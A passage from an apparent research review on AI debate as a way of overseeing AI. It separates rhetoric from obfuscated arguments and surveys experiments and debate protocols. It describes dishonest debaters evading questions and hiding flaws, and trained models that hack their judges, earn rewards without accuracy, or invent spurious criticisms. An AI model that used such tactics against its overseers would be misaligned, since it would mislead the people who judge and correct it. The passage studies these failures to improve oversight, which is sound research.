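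Even this judge can assess only the steps she is shown, so a speaker might still mislead her by hiding the flawed one. Barnes and colleagues found that free-text debates did not work reliably even with very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. This suggests that intelligence and effort are not enough when a debater keeps changing the subject, though it is not a direct test because those judges were not immune to style.

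### Checking every step of a very long argument

An obfuscated argument works only if the flawed step goes unexamined. Mathematicians can now examine every step of some enormous arguments by writing them as formal proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Because this takes so many steps, a computer normally does the checking.

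On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI system. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs, with no version for people to read. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026). The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

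*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) describes some of the checks on the proof, which consists of 175,187 files. One independent checking program accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds, running 64 processes at once, and another took about 28 minutes with 80. If one file had contained an error, a person who read 1,000 files chosen at random would have had about a 0.6% chance of opening it, whereas the programs checked every file.

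Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that both versions passed his checks, although the original was more than 200 times as long. By contrast, Torres describes a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI, which another mathematician posted on the day of Alpöge's announcement. An expert had been reading it for months, but within hours other readers using AI models reported problems. Nobody suggested dishonesty, but the draft was evidently long enough for problems to escape a careful reader.

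Alice could not get an obfuscated argument past such a checker. In the RSA-2048 debate, the dishonest side can rest its case on many plausible claims of the form "there is no prime factor in this interval". Lean would require a proof of each claim, however plausible, and the false claim cannot be proved.

Lean combines two of the changes in the table, because it checks every step and is unaffected by style. A person who checked every step might still accept a false one that a good speaker had explained well. She would also make honest mistakes. If she wrongly doubted 1% of correct steps, she would raise about ten false alarms in a sound argument of 1,024 steps. But the debaters could argue about those ten or so steps, which is far easier than searching for one bad step among a thousand.

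Rhetoric can also affect how people describe what a machine has checked. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, writes a Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. But Lean counts zero among the natural numbers, so a = b = c = 0 makes his statement false. Someone therefore has to confirm that the formal statement matches the words. Buzzard found that for about 38 of 290 recent OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who heard only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had vetted the formal statement in advance, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge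 had proved exactly that statement.

Few of the disputes that trouble novices could go through this process. Nobody can write the health effects of nitrogen oxides as a formal proof. Barnes and Christiano also point out that with enough computing power to check every step, nobody would need a complicated debate. The Riemann proof supports the narrower point that an argument's length can hide a flaw only when checking is incomplete.

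### Telling the honest debater where the flaw is

By definition, neither debater knows where the flaw in an obfuscated argument is, so an argument stops being obfuscated once the honest debater learns where its flaw is. If someone gave him a prime factor of RSA-2048, he could state it, and the judge could confirm it with one division. In the tree of 1,024 claims, he would choose correctly at each of the ten splits and reach the false claim every time, instead of once in 1,024 attempts.

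A poor speaker may fail to persuade people even when he knows what is wrong with the opposing argument. Gorgias's brother presumably knew why his patients were wrong to refuse treatment, and still couldn't persuade them. The same difficulty came up in the OpenAI project. One physics debate was about an iceberg in a tub, with a large bubble of air inside the ice. A debater argued that when the air escaped, the iceberg would sink lower and push aside more water, so the tub would overflow. This argument uses "the iceberg" to mean both the ice alone and the ice with the air inside it. The ice alone does push aside more water once the air has gone, but the ice and air together had been pushing aside just as much before.

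An honest debater can see the switch but may be unable to get it across. He has to explain both meanings to someone who doesn't know physics, and the rules gave him only 250 characters for his objections. If he attacks the claim about displacement, his opponent claims to have meant the ice. If he attacks the claim about spilling, his opponent claims to have meant the ice and air together. Barnes and colleagues say that pointing out the switch might sometimes work but did not seem to work reliably.

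### What the OpenAI project managed to fix

The OpenAI team's work comes close to a natural experiment comparing rhetoric with obfuscation, though the team did not set out to compare them. It changed the rules whenever it found a new way for dishonest debaters to win, so the order in which the changes fixed problems is some evidence of what caused those problems.

The first problem to appear in the debates was evasion. The dishonest debater ignored questions, pretended not to understand them or asked new ones, and the judge lost track of which objections still needed an answer. The team replaced free discussion with structured rounds, each narrower than the last, and whoever won the final round won the debate.

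This let a debater make true claims that gave a false impression, because the opponent had to attack one of them and none was wrong. The team therefore added a question to each round about which answer the claims supported when taken together. Barnes and Christiano call this "meta-debate". The honest debater could choose that question for the next round and explain why the impression was false.

Ambiguity was harder to deal with, and the team used cross-examination to address it. Suppose a dishonest debater claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). He argues that there are three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, he has counted 5 twice. If it does not, the second figure is wrong, because 7 is the only prime left. He wants to see which part his opponent attacks before deciding what he meant.

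With AI debaters, the rules can prevent this by requiring a saved copy of the debater from when it made the statement. Its opponent can later ask the copy what "between" meant. The copy does not know how the debate has gone since, so it cannot pick the convenient meaning. If copies give different answers, the opponent can show the judge. People cannot be copied, so in human debates the team let a debater go back and change his argument if the other side's answer surprised him.

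The team also dealt with exaggerated confidence. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a debater who calls it 99.99% certain will look better than an honest opponent 98% of the time. The team proposed scoring debaters on how accurate their probabilities were, so that overconfidence would be penalized more heavily when the claim turned out false.

Another rule came closer to addressing obfuscation. An honest debater may know that claims A and B cannot both be true, but not which of them is false. If he can only give each a 50% chance, the judge doesn't learn that they conflict. The new rule let him say that A has a 50% chance of being true, and that B has no chance if A is true. This accurately states what he knows but doesn't narrow the dispute. In the logic example, Alice defends a false claim F by asserting A and "A implies F". If A is true, then "A implies F" is true only if F is,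 so Bob's objection brings the debate back to F.

Barnes and Christiano report that their latest rules included all these mechanisms and still did not solve the obfuscated arguments problem. This may be because each mechanism lets the honest debater use something he knows or can make his opponent reveal. A cross-examined copy of Alice can truthfully answer that she doesn't know where the flaw in her argument is, which doesn't help Bob find it.

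This evidence is suggestive at best. The team did not publish win rates before and after each change, and described cross-examination only as promising in several practical examples. Obfuscation may also have appeared last because dishonest debaters didn't need it while easier tricks still worked. That would explain why it appeared late, but it wouldn't explain why rules that forced debaters to be precise failed to stop it.

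### Separate requirements in a safety case

UK AISI, the government institute that later took up this work, treats the two problems separately in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting, here research inside an AI company. The sketch lists "good human input" and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements because they support different parts of the safety case.

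The sketch describes a hypothetical process that would take far too much computation to run. It would write out every possible argument and counterargument on a question and have a simulated human judge consider every path through them. Debate is supposed to give the same answer while following only one path. The safety case therefore needs to show both that debate gives the same answer as the full process and that the full process usually gives true answers.

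The full process would expose the flaw in an obfuscated argument, but a debate between limited debaters might not, so the two can reach different answers. Biased judges can make the full process itself reach a wrong answer. If certain claims play on judges' emotions or prejudices, the judges will get those claims wrong however many paths they consider. UK AISI expects random mistakes to average out over training, but not systematic ones. In the table, checking every step likewise defeats obfuscation but not a speaker who can mislead whoever does the checking.

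The remedies differ as well. Against obfuscation, UK AISI proposes prover-estimator debate, a set of rules that requires stability, meaning that small errors in the sub-claims do not change the conclusion. For human error, it suggests trial debates on questions with known answers, better tools for judges, and letting debaters block claims that people are likely to misjudge. Prover-estimator debate does not stop a debater from using a word in one sense in one sub-claim and in another sense elsewhere. Cross-examination can catch this, but it does not address obfuscation.

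A designer could list two requirements for a single problem, so the list is weak evidence of two different failures. The reasons for separating the requirements are stronger evidence. UK AISI itself concludes that the whole argument is not strong with current techniques, and it had no evidence that real questions meet the stability condition.

### Is obfuscation a kind of rhetoric?

A defender of the identity view can object that building an obfuscated argument is itself a skill aimed at an audience. Barnes and Christiano's recipe includes choosing sub-claims that sound like something an honest debater would say. If rhetorical skill means the ability to make an audience accept a claim whether or not it is true, Alice has it. On this view, the debaters in the first row of the table were not properly matched, because Alice was better than Bob at this kind of argument.

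Bob could learn the recipe, but it would not help him find Alice's mistake. He could use it to build a long argument that she couldn't refute either, which would leave the judge with two unrefuted arguments. Ordinary polish, by contrast, can help an honest debater explain real flaws to the judge successfully more often. Obfuscation may therefore be a rhetorical skill under a broad definition, but honest debaters gain little by learning it.

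It is fair that the judge in the second row is perfect only on single steps, because judging Alice's whole approach takes a physicist's experience, and a judge who had it would no longer be a novice.

A stronger objection is that debaters mix tactics in free-form debate, and one tactic can make another more effective. For example, errors are harder to find in a vague claim. Barnes and colleagues' formal description of ambiguity sounds a lot like obfuscation. They imagine a very long computation whose state at any moment is too large to write out for the judge. The dishonest debater describes the halfway state vaguely, and the opponent can't tell whether the error comes before or after it.

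The two situations still differ in who has the missing information. In the ambiguous debate, the honest side needs to know what its opponent means, and cross-examination can make the opponent commit to an answer. In the debate about the pipes, neither side knew which step was wrong, so questioning could not have revealed it.

### One loss of evidence with two causes

An intermediate view accepts the main point of each side. For the judge, there is one problem, which is that an argument's survival tells her little about whether it is sound. This can happen for two reasons. Let f be the chance that the honest debater finds a flaw if there is one, and c the chance that the judge accepts his objection once he has found it. Leaving aside mistaken objections that happen to succeed, the chance r that she accepts a rebuttal of a flawed argument is

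r = f × c

Rhetoric lowers c, and can also raise s by making sound arguments look refuted. Obfuscation lowers f. The judge's confidence should depend only on r and s, so it doesn't matter to her whether c or f is low. It does matter to someone who wants to improve the debate, because the two problems need different fixes.

Raising one factor barely raises r when the other is close to zero. A better judge would help Ben because his f is 0.9. But if f is 0.01, raising c from a third to 1 raises r only from about 0.003 to 0.01, and an argument's survival is still almost no evidence for it. On this view, Goldman's critics were mostly writing about c, and Barnes and Christiano about f, so completely solving either problem could have left the other in place.

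The practical importance of the distinction depends partly on whether honest debaters win once both sides are equally skilled. If they regularly win, even on questions that allow long and fragile arguments, then obfuscation is rare or weak and rhetoric is the main danger. If they keep losing, something besides unequal skill must be the cause. It might be obfuscation, or some false answers might be more attractive. To tell which, researchers would have to check whether the honest debaters knew where the flaws were.

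The answer also depends on whether debate rules can stop obfuscated arguments. If they can, but judges are still as easily swayed by a skilled debater, the two failures are separate in practice, because a designer could remove one and still face the other. If no practical rules can stop them, a judge would have to recognise for herself which questions invite such arguments. That probably takes knowledge of the subject, so obfuscation would look much more like the problem novices have always had with experts.

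## Experiments on whether equally skilled debaters lead judges to the truth

Most experiments on AI debate match the debaters' skill, usually by having two copies of one language model argue for opposite answers. If the judge has to choose between a right answer and a wrong one, her accuracy equals the share of debates that the honest debater wins. In the main results of four studies since 2023, honest debaters won between 58% and 88% of debates in front of human judges. The honest debater therefore seems to have an advantage when skill is equal, though its size varies widely.

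These wins do not show whether an honest debater can find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. If the flaws in an experiment's arguments are easy to find, f, the honest debater's chance of finding them, is high. The results then mostly reflect c, the chance that the judge accepts the debater's objection, and therefore rhetoric.

### Debates about stories the judge has not read

The first clear successes came from a reading task. Two debaters read a science-fiction story and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge sees only short quotations from the story, which the debaters choose and a computer confirms are genuine.

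In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, people took every role, and 12 of the 19 participants belonged to New York University's debate team. Judges could question the debaters and decide when to stop, but each extra round slightly lowered their score. Judges chose the right answer more often after a debate than after hearing a single consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate had no advantage.

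Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had better results with models as debaters. Model judges got 48% of the questions right without help and 76% after a debate, while human judges improved from 60% to 88%. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small model by having it debate itself, with rewards that depended on the judge's confidence in its answer. The training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points.

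| Study | Judges | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy after one consultant |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | People | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | 76% | 54% |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Language model | 77% | 68% |

Khan and colleagues also made their debaters more persuasive by having a model write several versions of each argument and keeping the one most likely to win over the judge. Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. Persuasiveness helped both sides of a debate, but it helped the side with the right answer more. Hackenburg's persuasion experiments had left open whether a competent opponent would prevent the loss of accuracy that came with persuasive skill, and on these stories one did.

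It is less clear that the judges learned anything from the debaters' replies to each other, which Goldman's test depends on. Arnesen and colleagues also had the judge read speeches for both answers when neither speaker had seen the other's. Accuracy was 75%, against 77% for real debates. Debates in which each side spoke once, with no chance to reply, worked as well as debates with two turns each. Either the debaters refuted each other badly or the judge got little from their refutations. The judge seems to have compared the quotations on each side and decided which answer they supported. In Goldman's terms that is direct justification, and it was possible only because anyone can understand a quotation from a story.

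Hiding the story from the judge also gives debate an advantage that has little to do with argument, because the debaters show her text she could not otherwise see. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and image reasoning. Debate beat consultancy on all of them when the consultant was randomly assigned a side. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat a judge answering the question alone.

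The reading tasks mostly test whether a judge can resist a persuasive falsehood. The stories average about 28,000 characters, which a person can read in under half an hour, and a wrong answer will usually conflict with some passage that the honest debater can quote. That makes f high, though not perfect. In 46% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. More skill should fix such omissions, as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* points out, whereas an obfuscated argument would still work if both debaters became more skilled. The same study attributes 52% of the errors in consultancy to "obfuscating", but uses the word to mean that the consultant kept relevant evidence from the judge.

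### Judges who already have an opinion

People often already have a view on public questions, whereas a judge who knows nothing about a story has no reason to favour either answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical beliefs about COVID-19. The participants judged claims about the disease, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacteria and viruses than surgical masks. Either two copies of GPT-4o debated, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false, or a single copy argued for a side picked at random.

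Debate raised accuracy from 63% to 70%, whereas consultancy left it at about 60%. The difference was largest among people with mainstream beliefs, who switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of consultancy sessions and 9% of debates. Sceptics improved by seven points after debates and by five after consultancies, a difference that could be due to chance. So an opponent helped mainly by stopping people from being talked out of correct answers.

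*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, used less familiar subjects. One pair of statements was about whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported exploratory research. The researchers chose judges so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in three turns of up to 100 words each. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58%.

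Despite this correction, the odds that the winner was right were only about 1.4 to 1. Combining several people's votes and giving confident judges more weight helped more, raising accuracy from 46% to 65%. Group discussion of the debate did not improve on people's individual judgements.

The results for model judges were more mixed than the study's title suggests. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which may be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. In other trials, the researchers instructed model judges to hold true or false beliefs, and most of these judges changed little after a debate. But they may have kept their beliefs only because they were following instructions, whereas the human judges were sincerely mistaken.

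When a panel of judges made up of copies of one model discussed a debate, judges who were right but outnumbered gave up their answers more often than judges who were wrong and outnumbered. The opposite was true in panels of different models. Goldman's warning about a guru's followers seems to apply to panels of identical judges too.

Both studies measure how well a judge resists persuasion when an opponent is present. Rahman and colleagues gave the debaters relevant scientific sources, so the honest one could often cite research that bore directly on the claim. In the October study, the 300-word limit left the dishonest debater little room to build a long argument. Neither study gives much reason to think f was low.

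### Debaters who argue against their own beliefs

In most debate experiments, "dishonest" only means that a debater has to defend the wrong answer. A debater that believes the wrong answer is not lying, and might defend it as well as its opponent defends the right one. Carro, Mester and colleagues therefore measured what models believed before they debated (*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, 2025).

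Carro and colleagues asked four models 300 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, repeating each one in different words. They kept the 145 on which every model gave a stable answer. Debaters won more often when they argued for the position they had favoured beforehand. The researchers take this as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Another possible explanation is that debaters won with their own views because the judge already leaned that way. The judge was also a language model, and models trained on similar material may share moral opinions. The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment cannot show that sincere debaters lead judges to the truth. When another model compared arguments that a debater had written for and against its own view, it rated the insincere ones higher, especially for clarity and relevance. The more polished arguments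 were less persuasive, so a novice may not be able to recognise insincerity by clumsy argument.

Carro and colleagues also found that debaters preferred to defend positions that suited a description of the judge, even when those positions conflicted with their own beliefs. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker had a significant advantage, probably because the first speaker could not answer the last speech. Most other studies have both debaters write at the same time to avoid this.

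Even if sincerity does help a debater, it may not help against an obfuscated argument. A debater who builds one is insincere about its conclusion but about almost nothing else, so she has little to be insincere about when the debate narrows to a single step.

### Weak judges on code, logic and mathematics

Researchers can also test debate on problems whose answers a computer can check. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (June 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested it on programming, logic puzzles and competition mathematics. A strong model proposed a solution, a copy of it acted as critic, and a weaker model from the same family judged whether the solution was correct.

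Debate raised judges' accuracy in five of eight combinations of subject and models, by between 2.5 and 10.9 percentage points compared with a consultant who defended the solution alone. It did not help the weakest judge, a model with 4 billion parameters, in either code or mathematics, or a somewhat larger judge, gpt-oss-20B, in code.

One of the five successes is doubtful. On mathematics, gpt-oss-20B, acting as judge, scored 0.68 after a consultant's one-sided defence and 0.75 after a debate, on a scale that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. But it also scored 0.75 when it saw only the solution. The critic in the debate offset the harm done by the one-sided defence but didn't improve on the judge's score without any arguments.

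*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), an earlier paper on the code and logic results, gives two conditions for success. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says. When gpt-oss-20B judged code correctly without a critic, it had verified the solution for itself in 67% to 82% of the cases the researchers reviewed. With a critic, this fell to between 16% and 31%, and the judge mostly summarised what each side said.

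The more capable judges nearly always did some checking of their own but still relied heavily on the critic. One of them judged 88% of cases correctly when the critic was right and 47% when it was wrong. Part of that gap probably exists because critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judges were likely "just rubber stamping". This would be closer to what Hardwig's layperson does, trusting an expert without being able to assess the reasons, than to weighing an exchange. Rebuttals made no difference, and the whole gain came from the critic's first message.

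The critic could agree with the solution if it thought the solution was right. One commenter objected that this was not adversarial debate, and Elasky and colleagues agreed. Their results therefore show how well a weak judge uses honest but fallible advice, and are weak evidence about how such a judge would cope with a skilled liar.

They also write that obfuscated arguments are not directly a concern here, because the theory of obfuscation assumes a different form of debate and particular limits on computing power. That reason is not convincing on its own, since obfuscated arguments first appeared in physics debates between people. A better reason is that these tasks let a critic prove an answer wrong without finding the mistake in it. For example, a critic can show that a program is faulty by giving one input that produces the wrong output, without knowing which line is to blame.

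### Training debaters to win

Training puts much more pressure on the judge than a single debate does, because the model practices against the same judge for thousands of rounds. A model rewarded for satisfying the judge may learn to do so without being correct. Researchers call this judge hacking, and it is a new form of the rhetorical problem.

In July 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment studied best-of-N, a substitute for training that uses less compute. A model wrote many answers to a question, and the researchers kept the ones the judge scored highest. On programming problems, selecting more strongly for the judge's approval made the chosen answers less accurate, a failure called judge hacking. This largely stopped when the judge also saw a critique of each answer. Adding a rebuttal further improved accuracy on programming and visual puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs.

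Selecting the critiques that were most effective with the judge made no measurable difference, so a critic that had not practised against the judge worked as well as one that had. But the experiment had only 28 questions, because each needed more than 50,000 pieces of text from the debaters and cost about $500. Arcadia Alignment says the experiment could not have detected a small effect.

Its critics also had to do all their thinking in front of the judge. They would announce a flaw, realise that it was not one, and try again, perhaps reaching a real mistake only after several false alarms had made the judge suspicious. This complicates the formula r = f × c, because the two chances are not independent. A debater who struggles to find a flaw loses credibility while searching in public, which can make it harder to convince the judge once the flaw is found.

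Full training in debate has had mixed effects. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) describes work by Wells and others, who trained models to debate mathematics before a weaker judge. The models' solutions became more accurate, but the critics learned to win with spurious criticism, and judge hacking got worse.

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind obtained a better result in August 2026. They trained a model on competition mathematics, with a fixed, weaker model as the judge. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. The model's rewards rose throughout training, but its accuracy peaked and then fell, a pattern called reward hacking. In the other version, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected the solution. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy levelled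 off instead of collapsing.

The highest accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Stable accuracy probably matters more than the two extra points, because without the true answers, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

This success depended on a limit to how much the critic could write. Without one, the critic soon won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's bias toward long answers. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is the default outcome of debate training unless the rules restrict the players. A limit of up to 150 words kept the critic from winning almost every debate. The limit may have reduced rhetoric, but it also leaves little room to explain a subtle error, so it may have made some real flaws harder to demonstrate.

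When the researchers weakened the judge further, letting the solver reply to the critic became useful. The critic had begun to invent errors, and the judge often believed them. The solver's reply restored nearly all the lost accuracy by lowering s, the chance that the judge accepts a rebuttal of a sound argument. This may explain why replies made no difference in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, whose critics seldom invented objections.

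In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say that they mostly do not mind whether the critic is honest. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. After training, they discard everything in the debate except the solver's first answer. They care mainly that the solver learns to give answers that survive attack.

Training can work even if many individual verdicts are wrong, provided that good solutions receive higher rewards on average than bad ones. But a novice watching a debate wants to know which side is right in that debate, and a critic that attacks everything gives her little evidence of that. Wells's models became more accurate while their judge became less accurate, so a trained debater's accuracy is poor evidence that a novice could trust its wins.

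One of the Google DeepMind experiments comes close to separating the two problems. The researchers trained a critic using the true answers. It learned to say accurately whether a solution was right when that was its task, but it improved only slowly when its task was to convince the judge of the truth. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or that its verdicts were too erratic to learn from. On that reading, the critic resembles Ben, who knows what is wrong but can't communicate it.

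But the critic could also resemble Bob, who knows that the conclusion is false but not where the mistake is. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know whether the critic had located the faulty step. The experiment recorded only whether the critic could classify a solution and whether it could convince the judge.

### Why obfuscation could have gone unnoticed

In 2025, Irving, by then at the UK AI Security Institute, wrote that experiments since the original work on obfuscated arguments had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". He wanted more experiments with human participants and datasets built to probe for obfuscation. He also said that Barnes's experiments had set a higher standard for success than some of the later ones.

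An experiment can include too few debates to detect the effect of obfuscated arguments. Suppose that honest debaters normally win 88% of debates, but that on one question in 20 the dishonest side can build an obfuscated argument that always wins. Overall accuracy would fall to about 84%. Researchers would need roughly 1,000 debates with such arguments allowed and 1,000 without to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. An average of 84% would still look like a success compared with 74% for a consultant. A target such as the 90% that Barnes's team set would draw attention to the debates that honest debaters keep losing.

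Using only questions on which obfuscation is possible would help researchers far more than adding debates. If obfuscation cut accuracy on those questions from 88% to 50%, about 20 debates of each kind would be enough to detect the drop.

The debaters may also have had no reason to obfuscate. Most of those in the early studies were models that had never been trained to win debates, and those that had may have been able to win with easier tricks. Arnesen and colleagues, who did train their debaters, say that stronger models might still discover obfuscated arguments. The 2026 studies, which came after Irving wrote, do not fill this gap in the evidence. They use more capable models and harder problems, but most of their tasks have short, checkable answers and leave little room for argument.

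### A test that would separate the two problems

Researchers could distinguish rhetoric from obfuscation by controlling how hard the flaw is to find and recording whether the honest debater found it. They would need flawed arguments in which they know where the mistake is but neither debater does. Mathematics is a promising source because a proof checker can help establish that a step is false. The questions should not allow a shortcut, such as a counterexample, that would let the honest debater win without finding the false step.

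The two debaters should be copies of one model, or people who regularly swap sides, so that neither is the better speaker. The researchers would then vary how hard it is for the debaters to find the flaw. They could hide one false step among 10, 100 or 1,000, or change how much private reasoning the debaters can do before they speak. Arcadia Alignment used critics with no private reasoning, but did not run the same debates with critics that could reason first.

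Before each reply, the honest debater would tell the researchers privately which step it thought was false and how sure it was. The private answer is needed because a debater under pressure may guess or bluff in its public objection. Comparing the private answers with the true location gives f. The share of correctly located flaws that the judge then accepts gives c.

In half of the debates, the researchers would tell the honest debater where the flaw is. This would set f to 1 without changing the judge. The table shows how r would change with the earlier figures for Ben and Bob, and in an added mixed case.

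| Cause of the honest debater's losses | f | c | r when he has to search | r when he knows where the flaw is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhetoric (Ben) | 0.9 | 0.33 | 30% | 33% |
| Obfuscation (Bob) | 0.3 | 1 | 30% | 100% |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.6 | 30% | 60% |

An experiment that measured only judge accuracy could give the same result in all three cases. Lengthening the argument would also help tell them apart, because it should lower r for a debater who has to search for the flaw but change it much less for one who already knows where it is.

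To measure rhetoric separately, the researchers could have a third party rewrite the objections in a plain or a polished style without changing their content. If the polished version wins more often, the judge is responding to style. The rewriting could not affect f, because the debater would already have named the step in private.

The experiment would also need sound arguments of every length, with a dishonest debater trying to make them look flawed. This would measure s and show whether a judge had just learned to distrust long arguments. If every argument were flawed, a judge who rejected all arguments of 1,000 steps would get a perfect score.

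## Debate rules meant to stop obfuscated arguments

Experimenters have not yet measured how often obfuscated arguments beat honest debaters, but theorists have looked for debate rules under which such arguments cannot win. They want the rules to guarantee both completeness, meaning that a debater with a correct claim can defend it, and soundness, meaning that an honest opponent can defeat an incorrect claim. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a judge could ensure soundness by rejecting every argument or completeness by accepting every one.

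Between 2023 and 2026, researchers published three sets of rules that offer some form of both guarantees. In each, Alice makes a claim and Bob disputes it. The rules have to work whether Alice is right or wrong.

### Writing out the whole argument

Under the rules in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Alice cannot leave anything out:

1. Alice writes down every step of her argument in a form that a person could check. Where a step calls for human judgement, she predicts what a person would say.
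2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge looks at that step alone. Alice wins if it is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

Suppose a researcher asks Alice to combine the existing studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn, leaving out any study with a clear methodological flaw. Alice leaves one out and predicts that 75% of people would agree that it is flawed. If Bob disputes this, human raters judge only that study. Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%.

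An obfuscated argument fails under these rules because Bob can read all of it. Each step is simple enough for a person to judge, and Bob can predict human judgements as well as Alice can, so he will recognise a false step. This takes him about as much work as Alice did. An honest debater can win this way even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. A longer argument doesn't require more human judgements.

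The rules also work for arguments that a single error would invalidate. Misplaced commas in laws and contracts have cost governments and companies millions of dollars, so someone who claims that a long contract is safe has to be right about every clause. Bob can read the whole contract and dispute one clause, and the judge then reads only that clause.

The guarantee is weaker when people disagree about the steps, because small errors in Alice's predictions can add up to an extent that depends on a number K. If no prediction is off by more than one percentage point, the probability of the final answer is off by at most K points. The number of human judgements needed grows with K², so the rules save the judge no work once K² is as large as the number of steps. Taken literally, the published rules would require tens of millions of human answers about the disputed step even if K were 1, though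 the constants in such proofs are usually far larger than necessary in practice.

The main drawback is that Alice must be able to write out the full argument, which may be too long if she relies on learned shortcuts. If she explains only the part that Bob disputes, obfuscation becomes possible again.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a way for Bob to expose Alice when she only pretends to know the answers to her sub-claims. If she says that certain ranges contain no factor of RSA-2048, Bob can multiply two large primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of her the same kind of question about the product. Because he knows the factors, he can catch her if she bluffs. But for some problems Bob cannot make up a suitable question whose answer he knows, and no one has found a general way to say how similar his question must be to the original.

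### Asking for probabilities instead of a flaw

In the original debate game, Bob loses if he can't say where Alice's argument goes wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reverse that burden in prover-estimator debate, in which Alice, the prover, has to say where Bob is wrong. Bob, the estimator, only gives probabilities:

1. Alice states her claim, and Bob says how likely it is to be true.
2. Alice splits the claim into a few sub-claims. She also says whether Bob's probability for the claim was too high, too low or about right.
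3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely they are to be true together. If these imply that his earlier figure was wrong in the direction Alice named, she gains points in proportion to the error. If it was wrong in the other direction, she loses points.
4. Alice chooses a sub-claim, and the two of them repeat the process with it.
5. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and this verdict takes the place of Bob's new estimates in the scoring.

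The logic example shows how this defeats an obfuscated argument. Alice defends a false claim F by asserting two sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives F no chance of being true and each sub-claim a 50% chance of being false. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing.

Suppose she then splits one of the sub-claims, which Bob has given a 50% chance of being true, in the same way. Bob says there is a 50% chance that both new claims are true, and a 25% chance for each that it is the false one. Each new claim therefore has a 75% chance of being true, and his figures are again consistent. After ten splits, he gives the remaining claim a probability of 1,023/1,024.

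If the judge finds the claim true, Bob's figure was too low by 1/1,024. Alice gains that much, before any weighting, if she said it was too low. But once in 1,024 times she will have reached the false claim, and she then loses 1,023/1,024. Her average gain is

(1,023/1,024 × 1/1,024) − (1/1,024 × 1,023/1,024) = 0

To do better, Alice would have to know where the flaw is. If neither debater can find it, her claim fails.

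Now suppose Alice is honest and Bob gives her true claim a low probability. She knows whether each sub-claim is true, so she can always continue with the one he got most wrong. He must either raise his estimates, contradicting his earlier ones, or keep them low until the judge overrules him. Later rounds carry more points, so Alice's eventual gain outweighs her earlier losses.

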